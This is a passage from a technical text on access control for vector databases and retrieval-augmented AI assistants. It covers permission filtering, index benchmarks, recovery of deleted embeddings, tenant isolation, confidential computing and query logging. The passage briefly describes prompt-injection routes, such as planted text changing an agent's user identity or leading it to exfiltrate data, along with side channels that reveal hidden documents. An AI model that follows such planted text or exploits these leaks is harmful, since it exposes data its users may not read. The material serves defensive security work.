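Logins and private networks keep outsiders out of a vector database, but every employee's questions still reach it through the assistant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that vector databases were introduced without the access controls that relational databases had gained over forty years. The software around the database therefore has to determine which chunks each person may read.

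The permission check has to run before the text enters the prompt. Giving the model everything and telling it to keep certain chunks secret is not an access control, because the instruction makes disclosure less likely without ruling it out. In the agent-memory tests described earlier, a similar rule reduced the theft but did not stop it. Xu and colleagues conclude that neither training the model to behave safely nor detecting injected instructions prevents extraction by itself. A permission check is ordinary code that compares the user's groups with the document's list of readers, and it gives the same result however the user words the question.

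### Where to apply the filter

An operator can filter after search, by searching the whole store and then removing the chunks the user may not read, or before search, by working out which chunks the user may read and searching only those. The operator can also build a separate index for each group, containing only that group's documents.

Suppose a warehouse planner asks when the Rotterdam supplier delivers. Of the ten closest chunks in the store, eight come from the contract and the price negotiations, which the planner isn't allowed to read. The planner is allowed to read the other two, an old email about delivery dates (ranked 4th) and a map of the loading bays (ranked 9th). A new timetable, which the planner is also allowed to read, is ranked 13th.

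| Method | Chunks that reach the prompt | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Ranks 1–10 | The old dates, possibly with confidential prices |
| Filter after search | Ranks 4 and 9 | The old dates |
| Filter before search, or separate index | Ranks 4, 9, 13 and the next seven the planner may read | The new dates |

Filtering after search kept the secret but gave the planner a wrong answer. The problem gets worse as a user's access narrows. If a user may read a share s of the chunks that match a question, and whether they may read one result is independent of the others, the chance that they can read none of the ten results is (1 − s)^10.

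| Share the user may read | Readable chunks in ten results, on average | Chance of none | Results needed for ten readable chunks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 11% | 50 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% | 200 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 1,000 |

Filtering after search can also reveal that hidden documents exist. If the assistant reports that it has left out eight results, the planner learns that the store holds eight confidential passages close to the question. The planner could then search for "closure of the Rotterdam warehouse" and infer from the number of hidden results that a closure is under discussion. Removing the message doesn't help much if the assistant normally lists ten sources and now lists two.

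The planner can learn more from the rankings. If the two remaining sources keep their original numbers, 4 and 9, the planner knows that three hidden chunks matched the query better than the email did. A user who can add files could write a sentence, search for something similar and see how many hidden chunks rank above it. The operator can prevent this by retrieving more results until there are ten the user is allowed to read, renumbering them, and never displaying totals from before filtering.

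### What filtered search costs

Filtering before search is awkward with the usual kind of index. Most vector databases link each embedding to its near neighbours in a graph, and a search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the question. When a user may read only a few chunks, most of the neighbours along the way are forbidden, and they can fill the list of candidates before the search reaches a permitted one.

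*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of filtering in three systems, using embeddings of film descriptions and reviews. FAISS took less than a millisecond to work out which entries passed the filter. The main effect was on recall, the share of the correct results that a search finds, which generally fell as the filter became narrower, whether the system filtered before or after the search.

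Milvus, an open-source vector database, was the exception. It keeps excluded entries in a separate list that it uses only to navigate the graph. If the filter excludes more than 93% of entries, Milvus ignores the graph and compares the question with every permitted entry, which took 1–5 ms for a typical block of data and found every correct result. pgvector, an extension for the PostgreSQL database, often used an approximate search when an exact one would have taken about as long. These tests filtered by film ratings and vote counts, so the results show how narrow filters behave in general. Permission filters could behave differently if the documents a group may read are all on similar subjects.

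Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, tested permissions directly, with 64 to 87 job roles per collection. They compared their own method, VEDA, with a single filtered index and with a separate index for every role. VEDA groups chunks that exactly the same roles may read, then copies or merges some groups within a storage limit, here 10% above the size of the data. The table shows searches per second at one typical setting.

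| Collection | Embeddings | Single index, filtered after search | Separate index per role | VEDA | Storage for separate indexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000,000 | 24 | 5,766 | 2,024 | 11.4 times the data |
| Text (PAPER) | 2,029,997 | 4.5 | 5,788 | 3,010 | 5.3 times |
| Amazon book reviews | 212,404 | 33 | 3,050 | 3,158 | 15.1 times |

Separate indexes were about 90 to 1,300 times as fast as the single one, but they stored every shared document once for each role. The single index was slow because the researchers made it examine more candidates for roles with little access, so that it would find enough readable results. Even so, its recall on the image collection fell to 0.90–0.93 when the questions concerned material outside the role's permissions, while VEDA's stayed at 0.99 or above.

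These speeds affect how many servers a company needs more than they affect any one user. At 24 searches a second, a search takes about 40 ms if the machine handles one at a time, and a user waiting several seconds for a model's answer would not notice the delay. The roles also came from artificial permission patterns. Han and colleagues recommend a single filtered index for users who are allowed to read more than 80% of the store, because little has to be filtered out.

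### How permission checks fail

A correct filter gives wrong results if the permissions it uses are out of date. Retrieval systems often copy permissions when they index a document. If the copy happens once a night, an employee who loses access at a random moment keeps it for another 12 hours on average and up to 24. The operator can shorten this delay by sending revocations to the index immediately, or can check permissions for the final results in the original system before adding them to the prompt. The second method needs only a few checks per question, but the assistant depends on the original system being available. If that system doesn't respond, the assistant should leave out any chunk it couldn't check.

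Revocation is also easier in some indexes than in others. In VEDA, withdrawing a role's access to one chunk moves that chunk to a different group and does not change the rest of the index. Han and colleagues describe this procedure but do not report tests of it.

Deleting a document can also fail to remove its embeddings, because many vector databases only mark them as deleted and skip them in searches. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 embeddings in Chroma and deleted 500 through its normal interface. Searches no longer returned them, but the researchers recovered all 500 from the index file. The type of FAISS index they tested had no delete function. They could not read Weaviate's files, but its disk use rose from 52.5 MB to 55.4 MB after the deletion.

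They then ran vec2text, the inversion method described earlier, on the deleted embeddings. From 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of those may be lucky guesses at common names. In a stricter test on 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the store, it recovered at least one name or place from nine of them. On real intensive-care notes, it recovered almost nothing. The deleted embeddings therefore certainly remain, but how much a thief can read depends on whether the inversion model suits the text. A thief with an old backup can also wait for a better inversion model and try again.

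Their remedy is to encrypt the embeddings and destroy the key when someone asks for deletion. This took 2.5 ms for 500 records, and vec2text recovered nothing afterwards. The method works only if the key is gone, and the researchers note that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, can leave it readable on the disk. They therefore recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware. An operator can also rebuild the index without the deleted entries, though older backups will still contain them.

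Another failure occurs when developers let the assistant search with the indexing software's account, as they sometimes do. That account can read nearly everything, so only a user ID passed along by the application keeps employees from seeing each other's data. Agno's *pinecone db*, a documentation page for developers of AI agents, includes a test that checks that Alice's agent cannot retrieve Bob's salary. If the software loses the user ID on the way to the database, the search runs with administrator access and returns the salary. The test first confirms that the search returned something, because an empty result would otherwise count as a pass. A safer design gives no permissions to a search that lacks a user ID.

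Finally, the permissions may have been too broad from the start. Suppose someone in the personnel department shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company by mistake, and nobody noticed for years because nobody knew the folder existed. Once the assistant indexes it, an employee who asks about pay rises gets the reviews, and every permission check passes. Only the folder's owner can correct the permission. Before indexing, a company can search for sensitive documents with unusually wide access and leave them out of the index until their owners have reviewed who should have access.

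### Carrying the user's identity through the system

To avoid losing the user's identity, the software has to pass it through every step in a form that the next step can check:

1. At login, the identity system issues a signed token that expires after a short time.
2. The application checks the signature and looks up the user's groups. It ignores any name or job title in the prompt, since a user can type anything there.
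3. The retrieval software adds the groups to the search. In an agent, the model may write the search terms, but it must not be able to write the user's identity, or planted text could change it.
4. The database applies the filter, and returns nothing if the identity is missing.
5. If the assistant calls another tool, the application gives that tool a new token that works only for this user and this purpose.
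6. The application stores the user's identity with any cached answer, memory note or log entry, so that it can repeat the check before anyone reuses the text.

Databases differ in how much of this they can enforce. Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* describes tokens that the operator can limit to reading or writing particular collections (named sets of embeddings). A token can also depend on a database record, such as an entry that lists someone as a manager, so that changing the entry cancels the token. But if the developer omits the access-level setting, the token gives full management rights.

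The limits on these tokens apply to whole collections. If many customers share one collection, the application still has to add the right filter to every search.

### Separating tenants

A company that serves other companies has to keep whole customers apart, and a mistake can expose one customer's entire store to another. There are four common ways to separate them:

| Separation | How it works | What can still go wrong |
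|---|---|---|
| Metadata field | All tenants share an index, and each record has a tenant ID that the search filters on | One search without the filter covers every tenant |
| Namespace | Each tenant has a named section, and a search covers one section | The application may supply the wrong name |
| Separate index or database | Each tenant has its own index, and possibly its own password | One administrator's key may open all of them; cost and maintenance grow with the number of tenants |
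| Separate encryption key | The system encrypts each tenant's data with a different key | The running database has to decrypt embeddings to search them |

Separate keys work best combined with another method. They protect the data on a stolen disk or backup, and destroying a tenant's key makes all copies of that tenant's data unreadable. They don't stop a faulty search from returning another tenant's data if the database can use every key. Searching encrypted embeddings without decrypting them, as described earlier, avoids this problem but still leaks information. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) describes an observer on the server who has no keys but can infer which records are related in meaning from which ones searches return together.

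Vendors mostly steer customers towards methods that use fewer resources. Qdrant's *Configure Multitenancy* recommends one collection with a tenant field for many small tenants. For a few large ones, it recommends a dedicated shard, a section with its own storage and index. It advises separate collections only when a limited number of tenants need strict isolation.

Pinecone's *implement multitenancy* gives each tenant a namespace, and every read or write has to target one. This is safer than identifying tenants by a metadata field, because a developer who forgets to specify the tenant can't accidentally search every tenant's data. Pinecone notes that namespaces isolate tenants only logically, while separate indexes isolate them physically.

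A shared index can leak information between tenants even when every search filters by tenant. Keyword search gives more weight to words that appear in fewer documents. In a simple version, the weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose an index holds 1,000 documents from several tenants, including one that a tenant added with the code name of a rival's secret project. If no other document contains the name, its weight is ln(1,000/1) = 6.9. If one other document does, the weight is ln(1,000/2) = 6.2. The lower score reveals that the other document exists, even though the tenant never sees it.

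Qdrant shares these statistics among all tenants in a shard by default. Since version 1.19.0, developers have been able to calculate them for one tenant at a time, an option the documentation presents mainly as a way to improve rankings. Operators can also withhold exact scores from users. Ordinary similarity scores don't have this problem because they depend only on the question and the chunk.

Default login settings depend on who runs the database. A self-hosted copy of Qdrant accepts requests from anyone who can reach it and listens on all of the machine's network connections, but Qdrant's own cloud service turns authentication on by default. Weaviate also sets up logins in advance for its cloud customers. It allows anonymous access in self-hosted copies, but strongly discourages this except for development and evaluation. These defaults help to explain the open databases described in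 the previous section, because a developer who installs a database for a quick trial and then puts it to real use without changing the settings leaves it open.

### Protecting data while a server uses it

Encryption on disks and networks doesn't protect prompts and weights during inference, because the server has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing protects them from the people who run the server. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system built from Intel processors and Nvidia B200 GPUs. In outline, a customer would use it like this:

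1. The processor starts the serving program in a protected virtual machine, and encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has.
2. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connections to the processor and to other GPUs.
3. The hardware produces a signed report that includes a measurement, or fingerprint, of the software that it loaded. This is called attestation.
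4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
5. If they match, the customer sends the prompt. A model's owner can use the same check before releasing the key to encrypted weights.

Confidential computing shuts out the cloud company's administrators, the software that manages its virtual machines, and other tenants on the same hardware, but not anyone who gets into the serving program itself, as in the NEAR AI break-in. Attestation identifies the program but can't show that it is free of flaws or that it doesn't save prompts, so the customer still needs a reason to trust it, such as published source code that outsiders have examined. Confidential computing also doesn't hide the size and timing of encrypted answers, or protect documents that the application stores somewhere else.

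The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access puts a device between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker vouch for an unprotected machine. Other attacks infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use, and Nvidia restricts precise timers and profiling tools in confidential mode partly for this reason. Asad and Grunseid say the technology protects data even from people with physical access, but they measured only its speed. Customers should assume that the technology protects much better against a dishonest administrator working remotely than against someone who can open the server.

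Measurements of its cost vary widely:

| Study | GPU | Loss of speed when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8%, shrinking with larger batches and inputs |
| *EnclaveX* (2026) | H200 | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |

Much of the variation probably comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations, but adds about 12 millionths of a second each time the processor sends the GPU an instruction. They simulated a model that needs 181 instructions for each round of tokens. Sending these instructions separately took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as one instruction, the difference fell to 4%.

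That fixed overhead is proportionally larger for a small model, which finishes each step quickly. The 35–63% loss in *EnclaveX* was for a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Asad and Grunseid's best-known figure, 1.5%, was for one with 229 billion running on four GPUs. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai and so have an interest in a low figure, but they also published the high ones. Their results don't include the time needed for attestation or starting the protected machine. The overhead was higher for training than for answering, at 10–13% on eight GPUs.

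### Quotas and query logs

None of these controls stops someone from copying documents they are allowed to read, but an operator can limit how much each account retrieves. Cisco's *Securing Vector Databases* recommends limiting the rate of queries to prevent overload. Such limits also slow copying.

A limit on how many different chunks an account can retrieve is better suited to countering theft than a limit on questions, because a thief has to keep retrieving new chunks. If each account may retrieve 1,000 different chunks a week, one account needs at least 100 weeks to copy a store of 100,000. The operator also needs a way to raise the limit temporarily for people with a good reason to read widely.

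The operator needs logs to enforce such a limit and to investigate a leak afterwards, but database logs alone may not be enough. Qdrant's audit log is off by default. When turned on, it records who made each request, when, and to which collection, but not which chunks came back. By default, the log starts a new file every day and keeps the latest seven. If the thief in the earlier example sent 50 queries a day for 40 days, the log would cover only the last seven days of the theft by the time it ended.

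The application should therefore keep its own record of the user, the time and the identifiers of the retrieved chunks. It can attach a tracing ID to each request. Qdrant copies that ID into its audit log, so an investigator can match the log to the application's record. Recording identifiers instead of text avoids creating another copy of the documents for a thief to steal. Logs don't prevent the first theft, and they help only if somebody examines them.

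### Matching controls to attackers

The first section distinguished seven positions from which an attacker can steal data. This table lists the controls most useful against each, including some from earlier sections:

| Position | Most useful controls | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Permission check before the prompt; limit on different chunks | Slow copying of permitted documents; files with permissions that are too broad |
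| Author of an indexed document | Blocking the ways an assistant can send data out | A channel the operator overlooked; permission checks don't help, because the assistant acts for an authorised employee |
| Another tenant | Namespace or separate database; separate cache and keyword statistics | A request with the wrong tenant's identity |
| Network observer | Padding, or turning off streaming | Total length and timing |
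| Reader of the database | Login, private network, encryption with keys kept elsewhere | Anything the running database decrypts for a valid login |
| Intruder on the server | Confidential computing, if the intruder controls only the host; limits on outgoing data | A flaw in the serving program |
| Provider or reseller | Confidential computing that the customer verifies; contracts on retention | Features that store files outside the protected machine |

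OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses gives much of the same advice for users and tenants. It recommends permission-aware stores, strict separation between groups of users and detailed retrieval logs. The US standards agency NIST publishes a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which includes enforcing access rules, giving each account the least access it needs and keeping audit records. A company has to work out where these controls apply in its retrieval pipeline, and the most important place is after the search, before the results enter the prompt.

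MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is organised around what attackers do. It includes theft through a model's inference API, and its countermeasures include limiting the number of queries. A company can use ATLAS to check that it has considered each route of attack, and the other two to choose controls.
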